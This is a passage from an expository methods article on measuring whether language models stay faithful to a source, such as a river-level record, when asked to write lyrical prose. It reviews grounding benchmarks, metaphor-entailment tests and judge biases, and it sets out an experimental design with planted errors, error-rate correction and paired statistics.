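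One of the two parts of scoring tests whether the response answers the request, so that vague answers don't score well. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' illustrations, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and gets the reply that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The reply is grounded in the document but useless to the user. In the original version, three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) assess this, and they disqualify a response only if all three find a major failure to follow the request. Disqualifying responses moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second and lowered its average score from 85.8% to 82.9%.

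The other part tests grounding. A response passes if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support. The final score is the average of the judges' separate verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own work. In their data, models rated their own responses about 3% higher than those of other models.

All-or-nothing scoring, which fails a response for a single ungrounded claim, penalises long texts. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being ungrounded, independently of the others. A response with 8 claims has a 0.98⁸, or 85%, chance of passing, while one with 30 claims has a 0.98³⁰, or 55%, chance. If a request for lyrical prose makes a model write more, its pass rate could fall sharply even though each claim is as reliable as before. A comparison of styles therefore also needs the error rate per claim.

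When the benchmark launched, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. A second version of the benchmark followed in December 2025 as part of a larger suite. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) describes it as extended, but *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) says the prompts are the same. The second version has new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly modified judge prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%. The lowest of the 15 models, o4-mini, scored 29.3%. Because the judges are different, the drop in the top score from 83.6% to 74.2% doesn't mean that the best models got worse.

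The most recent score available comes second-hand from a newsletter, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), which reported on 25 March 2026 that GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%. Newer models have come out since, so this is probably not the current best score.

The rest of the suite tests factuality on questions about images, trivia answered from memory, and questions that require web searches. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score but came fourth on grounding. OpenAI's o3 got 74.8% on the search questions and only 36.2% on grounding. A model's reputation for factual knowledge is therefore weak evidence that it will stay faithful to a source such as a river record.

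None of the benchmark's tasks calls for a literary register. Jacovi and colleagues told the prompt writers to avoid requests that needed a creative response, then removed any creative-writing tasks that got through. Some system prompts specify a style, and one of the published examples asks for a professional and formal tone, but that is still expository prose. The scores therefore measure how often models stay grounded when they write expository prose.

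Researchers could add "answer in lyrical prose" to the public examples and run them again, but they couldn't reuse the judging method unchanged. Its rule exempting some sentences from needing support in the source is harmless in a business summary, where those sentences are mostly pleasantries. In a poem, a judge could apply the exemption to "hoarding its warmth" and fail to check what the phrase implies about temperature.

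### An auditor that ignores tone

The more recent *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tests whether AI systems that decide complaints against banks respond to how people write. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 voices, which combined two age groups, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social and economic status. Their instructions were to keep every fact and change only the style. Priest checked the rewrites against the originals because a change in the facts, rather than the style, could explain a different decision.

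For this he used two language models as auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, neither of which had written the rewrites or decided the complaints. Each auditor compared an original with its rewrite and listed every factual difference. The prompt told it to ignore vocabulary, grammar, spelling, tone, politeness, formality, emotion and length, as well as reordering that didn't change what happened when. The differences it had to look for were in:

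- amounts of money
- dates and times
- the order of events
- who did what and who was responsible
- whether something happened at all
- how certain or strong a claim was
- what the writer asked for
- events, documents, accounts or institutions.

Another category covered anything else. For each difference, the auditor recorded whether the rewrite had added, left out or changed something, and whether the difference was material, meaning that a careful complaints handler could reasonably reach a different decision because of it.

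Some of these categories match the error types for figurative lines. For example, "The bank made an error" and "I think the bank may have made an error" differ only in certainty. Materiality also captures how much an error matters, which a plain error rate does not. In the river passage, the herons and the claim about warm water are both errors, but only the water temperature is likely to matter to someone deciding whether to swim.

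To validate the auditors, Priest included 100 complaints in which a model had deliberately changed the facts. Some changes added a documented bank error with a specific loss, and others made the problem the customer's own fault. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 99% of these complaints as materially changed and GPT-5.2 marked 98%, well above the 80% minimum Priest had set in advance. This is good evidence that the auditors detect large changes, but weaker evidence that they detect small ones. Priest didn't compare their verdicts with human ones.

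The main audit covered all 36 rewrites of 40 complaints, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Claude Opus 5.5 found a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 6.6%), and GPT-5.2 in 11.7% (6.2% to 17.8%). At least one auditor flagged 13.2%, but both flagged only 1.8%. These percentages are weighted to represent the full set of complaints. Most of the changes involved amounts, certainty, responsibility, or events and entities.

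The two auditors gave the same verdict on 84.5% of the rewrites, but each found no material change in most of them, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.16, where 0 again means chance agreement. The auditors agreed on nearly all the planted changes, but on ordinary rewrites they often flagged different texts. Priest acknowledges that the true rate of altered facts could even lie outside the range between their figures.

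He also checked whether dollar amounts and years matched the source exactly. Amounts differed in 0.3% of the rewrites and years in 1.0%. Both rates are far below those either auditor reported, which would be expected if many of the changes concerned responsibility or certainty.

A rewrite passed the full check if neither auditor flagged a material change and its dollar amounts matched the original. On average, about 30 of the 36 rewrites of each complaint passed. The failed rewrites explained little of the instability in decisions that Priest was studying. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 5.0% of the time, and 4.7% of the time when he counted only the versions that passed.

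A smaller sample suggests that the choice of style might matter. Priest also audited 150 texts that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in a standard style. At least one auditor flagged 6.5% of them (2.4% to 11.1%), compared with 13.2% (7.4% to 20.0%) for the personal voices. However, the intervals overlap, and the lower rate could be due to better instructions, because the standardising prompt was more explicit about keeping the facts, including the strength and certainty of each claim.

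The audit measures whether a text is faithful to the supplied source, not whether it is true. It compares the two texts in full, so it can also find omissions. Claim-by-claim checking misses these because it starts from the claims in the stylised text. Given the lyrical river passage, the auditor should list the Tuesday and Wednesday readings as missing.

The voices in the study are not literary, though, and an auditor told to ignore tone and vocabulary could miss false claims in a poem. In a complaint, "I was absolutely livid" can become "I was dissatisfied" without changing what the bank did. But in the river passage, the false claim about temperature comes entirely from the word "hoarding", and an auditor that treats that word as a vocabulary choice will miss the error. Giving the auditor the literal paraphrase alongside the poem would reduce that risk, as long as the paraphrase is right.

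## How reliable are the checkers on figurative language?

A checker that misreads metaphors can raise false alarms, for example by treating "shouldered" in "the river shouldered its way to 1.8 metres" as an unsupported factual claim. It can also miss errors, for example by accepting "hoarding its warmth" as decoration when the phrase makes a claim that the source doesn't support. If lyrical texts cause more false alarms than plain ones, an experiment will show a loss of grounding that never happened. If they cause more misses, a real loss may go unnoticed.

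*Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) examines ways of checking a related task, in which models write stories from scientific papers. A faithful story may use metaphors and analogies that the source paper lacks. People who reviewed one detector's output found mostly false alarms. The detector had mainly flagged explanations that kept the source paper's ideas but didn't match the wording of any sentence it had retrieved. A language-model judge also listed names and terms as invented when the source paper plainly contained them.

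### Early tests

Researchers usually test whether a program understands a metaphor by giving it two sentences and asking whether the first entails the second. *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) used 613 such pairs for metaphors. Experts wrote each metaphor by changing the verb of a literal sentence, for example from "The tax cut will help the economy" to "The tax cut will fertilize the economy". The metaphorical version should entail the literal one, but not a version with the opposite verb. RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on ordinary entailment pairs, got 88% right, where guessing would give about 50%. It handled familiar metaphors, such as fame that "kindled her ego", but failed on unusual ones. It also accepted that an avalanche which pulverised everything in its path had protected everything in its path, and a checker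 that made this mistake would pass a claim that the source contradicts.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*, paid people online to write new metaphors in pairs with opposite meanings, such as commitment "as sturdy as" oak or plywood. On the resulting test, Fig-QA, human volunteers picked the right meaning 94% of the time, and the largest GPT-3 model did so 68% of the time without training on the task. An off-the-shelf entailment model scored 50% with its usual three labels and 66% when it had to choose between the two meanings. A grounding checker can't use this forced choice, because it needs a third label for unsupported claims.

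Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022) worried that pairs differing by a single word gave models easy clues, so for *FLUTE* they had GPT-3 write fuller paraphrases and contradictions, which experts checked and corrected. They also added an explanation to each of the 9,000 pairs. FLUTE's metaphor pairs put the literal sentence first and the figurative one second. A grounding check needs this order because the source is usually literal and the text being tested is figurative. The two earlier datasets put the metaphor first, so they come closer to testing whether a program can paraphrase it.

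### Does word overlap matter more than metaphor?

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, ran a much broader test. They used the metaphors from these three datasets, calling the first one Figurative-NLI, and added two more datasets, IMPLI and Meta4XNLI. For IMPLI, annotators had rewritten metaphorical sentences literally, then written sentences that did not follow from the originals but kept as many of their words as possible. For example, "He absorbed the costs for the accident" entails that he paid them, but not that he absorbed the sunlight afterwards. Meta4XNLI is the most natural of the five because its metaphors were already in ordinary entailment pairs, not created by swapping in a word.

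Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested seven open models, ranging from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, with five prompts. Two prompts had the model answer "entailment" or "other", and two had it answer yes or no. In each pair, one prompt had no examples and the other had two, such as "My heart is broken" not entailing "I am happy". The fifth prompt told the model it was an expert linguist, explained the task and gave two examples. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri call this one chain-of-thought, a term that normally means letting a model reason step by step before it answers. However, the prompt called for only a yes or no, and the settings cut off every answer after five tokens (pieces of words).

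Small models' accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. On the Figurative-NLI pairs, Llama-3-8B scored 43% with the bare yes-or-no question, 63% when the prompt included examples, and 86% with the fullest prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Llama went only from 88% to 93%. Anyone who uses a small model as a checker therefore needs to test it with the exact prompt they plan to use.

The next experiment tested whether metaphor made the task hard. Another model, Command R+, rewrote every metaphorical sentence literally, and the seven models tried the pairs again. If metaphor was the problem, accuracy should have gone up. It did for some of the smaller models on some datasets, but the best of the seven, Qwen2.5-72B, did worse on all five datasets. The table gives its scores with the fullest prompt. Edit distance is the average number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair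 into the other, so a low number means the two look alike.

| Dataset | Pairs | Accuracy, metaphors | Accuracy, paraphrases | Edit distance, metaphors | Edit distance, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 613 | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 668 | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 598 | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 248 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 2,188 | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

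Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect the models more than metaphor does. Accuracy fell on the paraphrased sentences, which were slightly longer and shared fewer words with the sentences they were paired with. The models also scored highest on the two datasets with the most overlap.

The evidence for overlap is suggestive, but it is only a correlation across a handful of datasets. Meta4XNLI doesn't fit, since it has by far the largest edit distance and still came third, though its sentences are about twice as long as the others, which raises any count of character changes. The evidence for length is weaker, since Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest accuracy. A stronger test would keep the metaphors fixed and vary only the overlap.

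If the conclusion is right, it's a problem for anyone checking poems, because a lyrical text shares few words with a table of river levels even when it is faithful. A checker that relies on word overlap would tend to reject such a text. It might also accept a false line that reuses the record's words, such as "on Thursday the river sank to 1.8 metres", where only the verb is wrong.

### Literal paraphrases that aren't literal

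Bad paraphrases are another possible cause of the drop in accuracy. The prompt told Command R+ in capital letters not to include metaphors or idioms, but the model still turned "Her mind is a steel trap" into a sentence about a mind that is "very sharp", and it used the verb "arrive" for spring. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found such leftover metaphors when they read through pairs that Qwen2.5-72B had got right with the metaphor and wrong with the paraphrase. They don't report how many they found.

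They take the leftover metaphors as a sign that models can't tell metaphorical from literal language. This is weak evidence, because "sharp" and "arrive" are conventional metaphors that most people would also accept in plain prose.

Other paraphrases changed the meaning. A sentence about a woman who was a fashion house's muse for seven years became one about a woman who worked as its model. When asked whether the new sentence entailed that she was its muse, Qwen2.5-72B answered no. This was sensible, but it counted as an error because nobody had updated the answer key. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy was therefore caused by the paraphrasing.

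This matters for checking lyrical text because the procedure begins by restating each figure literally. A program asked to restate "hoarding its warmth" might return "keeping its heat to itself", which is no easier to compare with a thermometer reading. It might also return "the water was warm", which omits the claim that the temperature held steady, so the checker would have no contradiction with the record to detect. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri recommend exhaustive human review of automatic paraphrases.

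The seven models tested are old by 2026 standards and mostly small, and they had no chance to reason before answering. A current model may well do better, so these scores are a poor guide to how often it would misread a poem. More recent experiments have tested newer models on the related question of whether a text's style affects their judgement of its content.

### Does style sway a judge?

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues gave an early warning in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of judges that compare two answers to a user's question and decide which is better. When they asked four such judges to rate style, correctness and other qualities separately, the competing models' style ratings correlated almost perfectly with their overall scores (0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness).

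They also altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Putting an important factual error into every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone, with instructions to leave the facts alone, lowered it by 96%. These judgments measured preference, though, and most users would also dislike obnoxious answers. A checker with a narrower job, such as comparing claims with a document, might be less affected by tone.

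Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four newer models the narrower task of judging whether a news article was real or fake. The main comparison used only real articles from one collection, 1,421 of them celebrity gossip and 379 hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the gossip and 7.4% of the hard news fake. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely called either kind fake and showed no comparable gap.

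To test whether gossip's often vivid, emotional style was causing the mistakes, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the gossip articles as sober news. DeepSeek-V3.2 called five of them fake both before and after the rewrite, correcting three mistakes and making three new ones. GPT-5.2 called 11 fake before and 16 after. The rewrites were also about 40% shorter, so the test didn't isolate style, but it suggests that the models' verdicts depended more on the subject matter than on the wording. Their explanations often treated claims about private lives as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as an inferior kind of evidence.

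The models had no source to compare the articles with, so the experiment measured judgements of factuality. A checker given the river record has less need to guess. But the experiment does show that a checker's false alarms can more than double from one kind of text to another, depending on the model. The remedy also worked better on one model than the other. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was an expert fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of its 155 false alarms without making it worse at spotting fake articles. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same prompt corrected three of 33 false alarms and created seven new ones. Telling a grounding checker that it is an expert reader of poetry may therefore not fix its errors.

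*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a grounding check. In it, 11 open models decided whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a written claim. Each claim appeared once with the original evidence and once with altered evidence that refuted it. A language model then rewrote the claims in five ways, for example to correct the grammar, impress reviewers or add caution. It also made two versions by inserting a single word, either decorative ("noteworthy") or hedging ("approximately").

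Accuracy mostly held up. To look for smaller effects, Wu and colleagues asked each model about every claim ten times and recorded how often it answered "supported". Cautious wording made all 11 models 2 to 9 percentage points more likely to give that answer for refuted claims. A single hedging word had a smaller effect in the same direction. The more impressive wording made six of the models slightly less likely to answer "supported" for claims that the evidence did support.

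These shifts seldom changed a verdict, because the models usually gave the same answer nearly all ten times, and a shift of five points matters only when a model is close to undecided. Wu and colleagues expect larger effects on more difficult or subjective cases, which would surely include many lines of poetry. But their rewrites were all academic prose, so the result doesn't show that checkers are robust to metaphor.

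### When people disagree about the right answer

Some of the rewrites may have changed what the claims meant, and a checker would be right to respond differently to those. Wu and colleagues had four researchers from their own team compare rewrites with the originals. Under their guidelines, two claims differ in meaning if some possible result would support one and not the other. "Approximately 20% better" therefore doesn't mean the same as "20% better", but "our fantastic method" means the same as "our method", because no table could show whether a method is fantastic.

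The annotators found that the rewrite kept the original meaning in 81.8% of their judgements. The figure ranged from 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers to 90.0% for those with one decorative word. The overall figure is probably a little too high, because the samples of cautious and hedged rewrites left out those with a hedge just before a number or a comparison.

Two annotators judged 109 of the claims, and they gave the same answer on 78.9% of them. That sounds high until we consider how often they would agree by luck. The answer was "same meaning" 83% of the time. Two people who handed out that answer at random, at that rate, would both say "same" on 69% of claims (0.83 × 0.83) and both say "changed" on another 3% (0.17 × 0.17), so they would agree on 72%. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

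> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is about 7 points out of a possible 28, or 0.25.

Wu and colleagues point out that kappa comes out low whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to this imbalance, is 0.71. The two values are compatible because the annotators agreed that most rewrites kept their meaning but often disagreed about which ones didn't. Some annotators were also stricter than others. One found a changed meaning in 4.7% of judgements and another in 32.7%.

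No checker can be more accurate than the labels used to assess it, so tests on lyrical text should separate disputed claims from those with a clear answer.

### Planting known errors

A checker that scores well on another test may not work on poems. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, treats a checker's score as depending on both the checker and the benchmark. A researcher comparing plain and lyrical texts therefore has to test the checker on both.

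The simplest way is to write texts in both styles, have people confirm that every claim is grounded, and then plant errors in some of them. For the river record, the planted lines might look like this:

| Type of error | Plain, with error | Styled, with error | Styled, no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | "The water warmed by Thursday" | "By Thursday the water had shaken off its chill" | "By Thursday the water had put on a chill" |
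| Magnitude | "The level doubled by Thursday" | "Thursday's river stood twice as tall as Monday's" | "Thursday's river stood half as tall again as Monday's" |
| Certainty | "The level rose again on Friday" | "Friday lifted the river higher still" | "Friday kept the river to itself" |
| Added detail | "There was fog on Thursday" | "Thursday wore a shawl of fog" | "Wednesday wore a veil of rain" |

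The last column is as important as the others because, without it, a checker could get a perfect score on the styled lines by flagging every metaphor.

The researcher then runs the checker on the whole set, without telling it which lines are which, and calculates its sensitivity and specificity for each style. Sensitivity is the share of claims with real errors that the checker flags. Specificity is the share of grounded claims that it passes. In Lai's experiment, for instance, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a specificity of 92.6% on hard news and 82.5% on gossip. Its sensitivity to fake entertainment stories, measured on a separate set, was only 51.3%.

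These numbers allow the researcher to correct the error rate that the checker reports. The claims it flags are the real errors it catches plus the grounded claims it wrongly rejects:

> observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the checker then flags grounded and ungrounded claims at the same rate and its verdicts provide no information about which are which.

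### A gap that isn't there

Suppose a model writes 10,000 claims in plain reports and 10,000 in lyrical prose, and 5% of the claims in each set are grounding errors, so the lyrical style has not raised the error rate. The checker catches 90% of the errors in both sets. It correctly passes 97% of the grounded claims in the plain reports, but only 88% of those in the lyrical prose, because it takes some of the metaphors literally.

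| | Plain | Lyrical |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 500 | 500 |
| Real errors flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Grounded claims | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Grounded claims flagged | 285 | 1,140 |
| Observed error rate | 7.35% | 15.9% |
| Corrected error rate | 5% | 5% |

After correction, the plain reports and the lyrical prose have the same error rate, 5%, even though the checker would report more than twice the rate for the lyrical prose. The calculation for the plain reports is (0.0735 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0435 / 0.87. For the lyrical prose it is (0.159 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.88 − 1), or 0.039 / 0.78. A nine-point drop in specificity is plausible, since DeepSeek-V3.2's fell ten points between hard news and gossip.

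A checker can also hide a real difference in error rates. Suppose instead that lyrical style doubles the true error rate to 10% and specificity stays at 97%, but the checker now catches only 46.5% of the errors because it skips poetic-sounding phrases. It would report an error rate of 7.35% for the lyrical prose, the same as for the plain reports.

The corrected error rate is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the researcher estimated the specificity of 88% from 200 grounded lyrical claims, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 83.5% to 92.5%. The corrected error rate would then range from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to about 10%. With 2,000 claims, the range would narrow to roughly 3% to 7%. Errors are rare compared with grounded claims, so most of the effort should go into collecting grounded lines rich in metaphor.

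Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, as they probably were for Priest's auditors of rewritten bank complaints. The measured sensitivity will then be too high and the corrected error rate too low. It helps to include errors that models have made and that readers found without the checker's help.

Finally, a checker may give different results when it is run again on the same text. When Lai reran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 249 gossip articles it had wrongly labelled fake, the label changed for 94 of them, even though the prompt was the same and the settings were meant to minimise randomness. A researcher should therefore run the planted lines and the real texts in the same session, and repeat both.

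## How can a test isolate the effect of style?

With a calibrated checker, a researcher can measure how often lyrical and plain texts contain grounding errors. If the lyrical texts contain more errors, the metaphors may not be the cause. Those texts may be longer, or the model may make the same mistakes whenever it departs from its source's wording. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher can give the model the same task with instructions that differ in one respect at a time.

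### Five instructions for one source

For the river record, every instruction could begin "Write a report on this record for the public, in about 120 words". The model receives the record and one of the instructions below in a new conversation each time, so that no version influences another.

| Condition | Added to the instruction |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Rewording | "Use fresh vocabulary and varied sentences, but no figures of speech." |
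| Mild style | "Use a lightly literary style, with one or two metaphors." |
| Strong style | "Write it as lyric prose, rich in metaphor." |
| Strong style with duty | "Write it as lyric prose, rich in metaphor. Make no claim, in a metaphor or otherwise, that the record doesn't support." |

Comparing error rates under strong style and plain instructions measures the total effect of asking for lyric prose, and comparing rewording with plain measures the effect of using different words. Comparing strong style with rewording therefore comes closest to isolating the effect of literary language. The mild condition adds a check, because style is a more believable cause if errors increase steadily as the style gets stronger.

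A researcher who doesn't also test ordinary paraphrases may blame style for errors that any rewording would cause. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and checked whether each rewrite stayed faithful to the original's level of certainty. One of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models changed the certainty in 74.8% of its rewrites in the style of a New York Times report, but also in 48.1% of its ordinary paraphrases, so news style added about 27 percentage points. For Llama 3.3, news style added only about five points, because that model already changed the certainty in 64.0% of its paraphrases.

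*KItCAT* (2026), which is about teaching models new facts, reprints a paraphrasing prompt that would be a good starting point for the rewording control. The prompt requires different vocabulary and sentence structure at about the same length, and forbids additions and omissions. That ban is an instruction to stay faithful to the source, so if the rewording condition includes it and the strong style condition doesn't, the two differ in more than style. The researcher should either leave the ban out or compare the rewording with the style condition that also requires faithfulness.

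The duty condition tests whether the model took "lyric prose" as permission to invent. If adding the one-sentence duty reduces errors to the level of the rewording control, the model could be both lyrical and faithful. If the errors remain, that misreading is a less likely explanation. The wording of the duty also matters. A prompt in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tells the model to change the tone and structure of a passage but keep every name, date and number. It doesn't forbid new details, so a model could obey it and still invent willows on the riverbank.

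A reminder to be faithful might also improve plain reports, so a sixth condition, plain with duty, is worth adding. Suppose the reminder lowers the error rate from 12% to 7% in lyrical texts and from 5% to 4% in plain ones. Then only four points of the five-point drop in lyrical texts are specific to style.

One wording of an instruction may have effects that an equivalent wording doesn't. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several equivalent wordings. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, but some models' answers to more than a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong. The study tested correctness rather than faithfulness to a source, but it's a good reason to write three or four versions of each style instruction.

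Faghih and colleagues also show how to check that two wordings are equivalent. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, had a model judge whether both versions asked for the same thing, and used an entailment model to confirm that each version implied the other. Human reviewers of about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that 92–98% were equivalent. A researcher can apply all three checks to the instructions, but only the shared-word check to the texts the model writes, because the other two would discard rewordings that changed the meaning, which are the errors the test is meant to count.

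### Sources that tempt the model to embellish

If every source is complete and eventful, the model may make too few errors in any condition to compare. The set should include records with missing values, like the blank Friday, because a model telling the story of a week may invent an ending. It should also include dull records. If the river stays at 1.2 m for four days, a model writing plainly can report that in one line, but a model told to write lyrically may write that the water was "gathering itself", which suggests that the river will rise.

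Some of the source's findings should clash with the requested mood. If the river is rising and the instruction asks for ominous prose, "The water kept coming" is accurate, but perhaps only by luck, since the model might have written it about any river. The researcher can test this by reversing the record, so that the river falls from 1.8 m to 1.2 m, and asking for ominous prose again. A faithful model will make something else ominous rather than contradict the readings to fit the mood.

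Invented or altered records also make it easier to tell which details the model took from the source. If the source described a famous flood, the model could fill gaps with true details it remembered.

### Length, claims and coverage

Longer texts tend to contain more errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies and changed only the requested length. About 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. The model wrote from memory and the checker used Wikipedia and Google, so the experiment measured factuality.

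The cause they found may also apply to grounding, though. Early errors did little to cause later ones. Accuracy fell mainly because the model used up what it knew well, and it fell further when the model stayed on one topic than when it moved between several. The river record has fewer than a dozen facts, so a model that has to write 500 words about it will use them all long before it reaches that length, in any style. The requested length should therefore suit the amount of information in the source and be the same in every condition.

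A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the language should fix the length of the texts. One who wants to predict what users will see should let the length vary, because if requests for lyric prose usually produce longer texts, users will also see the extra errors that come with the added length. A study can do both with the same sources.

Even at equal length, a lyrical text may contain fewer claims than a plain one, because it uses some of its words for rhythm and imagery. Suppose a plain report makes ten claims, the lyrical version makes five, and each has one error. The error rate per text is the same, but the rate per claim is 10% for the plain report and 20% for the lyrical one. The rate per text suits someone who reads a single bulletin and mostly cares whether it contains any error, while an editor deciding how far to trust each line needs the rate per claim. Counting any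 text with an error as a failure also penalises long texts, so a style that produces longer texts can look worse per text even if its error rate per claim is lower.

Neither rate penalises a vague text such as "The river rose, and there was rain". To measure what a text leaves out, before any model writes, the researcher lists the facts a good report should contain. For the river, the list might be Monday's level, Thursday's level, the amount of rain on Wednesday, the fall in temperature and the missing reading on Friday. The vague sentence contains none of these, so its coverage is 0 out of 5.

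FACTS Grounding disqualifies the vaguest answers, but a poem could pass that test and still leave out half the record. A graded measure of coverage is therefore better for comparing styles.

Whether unanswered questions are counted can change which model ranks higher, as results elsewhere in the same suite of benchmarks show. When Cheng and colleagues asked models trivia questions to answer from memory, OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right and GPT-5 got 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, against 1.9% for o3. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 58.2%. A model that says less when it writes lyrically could likewise look more faithful per claim while telling its readers less.

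### Did the model adopt the style?

If the model ignores the instruction and writes a plain report, the researcher will find no effect of style, because there was no style. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used a rubric for this that would suit a test of lyrical prose. A judge gives each text one of five labels:

- *Full match*: the requested style is clearly present throughout.
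- *Partial match*: the style comes and goes.
- *No match*: the text is in the model's default style.
- *Refuse*: the model declines all or a significant part of the request.
- *Derail*: the model goes off task or asks a question instead.

Jalal-Kamali had six models write texts and judge one another's. The judges went by the dominant register, so one plain sentence in an otherwise lyrical text didn't prevent a full match. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.789, though on a small set of prompts. On 20 requests with a style instruction, every model adopted the style at least 18 times. Without the instruction, a model's text still matched the style up to five times in 20. Texts from the plain condition therefore need style labels too, since some may turn out to be lyrical.

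This rubric measures register, not metaphor. A text could score as a full match for lyric prose because of its rhythm and vocabulary, yet contain hardly any figures of speech, so the researcher should also count figures of speech per hundred words. The count should be near zero in the rewording control and higher in the strong condition than in the mild one. It should also be similar with and without the instruction to stay faithful to the source. If that instruction halves the number of metaphors, errors may fall only because the writing became less lyrical.

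Different judges should assess style and grounding. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took a similar precaution when testing whether details about a user affect the answers to factual questions. It scored correctness separately from presentation, which included whether an answer used metaphors or examples, and didn't show the correct answer to the judge of presentation. In a test of lyrical prose, the style judge should see the text and the style instruction but not the source. The grounding checker would recognise the style if it read the full text, but the researcher can give it single claims in literal paraphrase, shuffled so that it can't tell which condition each one came from.

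Judges also should not know what the researcher hopes to find. Jalal-Kamali's judges normally received a note on what each prompt was designed to test. They repeated their original label 96.3% of the time when given the same instructions again, but only 86.6% of the time when the note was removed.

Models are most likely to refuse when the style clashes with the content. Jalal-Kamali, for example, asked models to comfort a friend whose father had just died and to be "excessively cheerful and playful". On 100 requests like this, Claude Opus 4.7 declined the framing and offered an alternative 91 times, and Llama 3.3 did so 12 times. Asking for a melancholy report about a healthy river is much less objectionable, so refusals should be rarer. But if a model refuses the hardest requests and the researcher drops them, the remaining lyrical texts will come from easier sources than the plain texts.

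The main analysis should therefore include every text the model wrote, whether or not it adopted the style. A second analysis can use only the sources whose styled text fully matched the style and whose plain text did not. The researcher can calculate the result twice, counting all refusals as grounded and then all as failures. If the conclusion changes, there were too many refusals to draw a conclusion. Texts can also stop in mid-sentence because the model reached the limit on output length. Jalal-Kamali found that this had happened with some models, partly because their hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, and had to raise it and repeat the analysis.

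### Comparing the pairs

Every source produces a plain text and a styled one, so the researcher can compare them source by source. Take an invented test with 200 sources and one text per condition:

| | Plain text grounded | Plain text has an error |
|---|---|---|
| Styled text grounded | 130 | 12 |
| Styled text has an error | 30 | 28 |

In total, 58 styled texts (29%) and 40 plain ones (20%) contain an error, a difference of 9 percentage points. For 158 sources, the two texts had the same result, so these say nothing about which condition is worse. McNemar's test uses the other 42. If style made no difference, those sources would split about evenly, like tosses of a coin. Instead they split 30 to 12:

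> (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7

A value this large would occur by chance with a probability (p) of about 0.0055. Jalal-Kamali used the exact version of the test, which is safer for small counts and gives 0.008. Chance is an unlikely explanation under either version. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 15 points, so the effect could be small or large.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise because some sources are hard in any style, and comparing texts from the same source removes that variation. Treating the data as two unrelated sets of 200 texts would widen the interval to between about 1 and 17 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model under two instructions. For error rates per claim, the researcher subtracts the plain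 rate from the styled rate for each source and averages the 200 differences.

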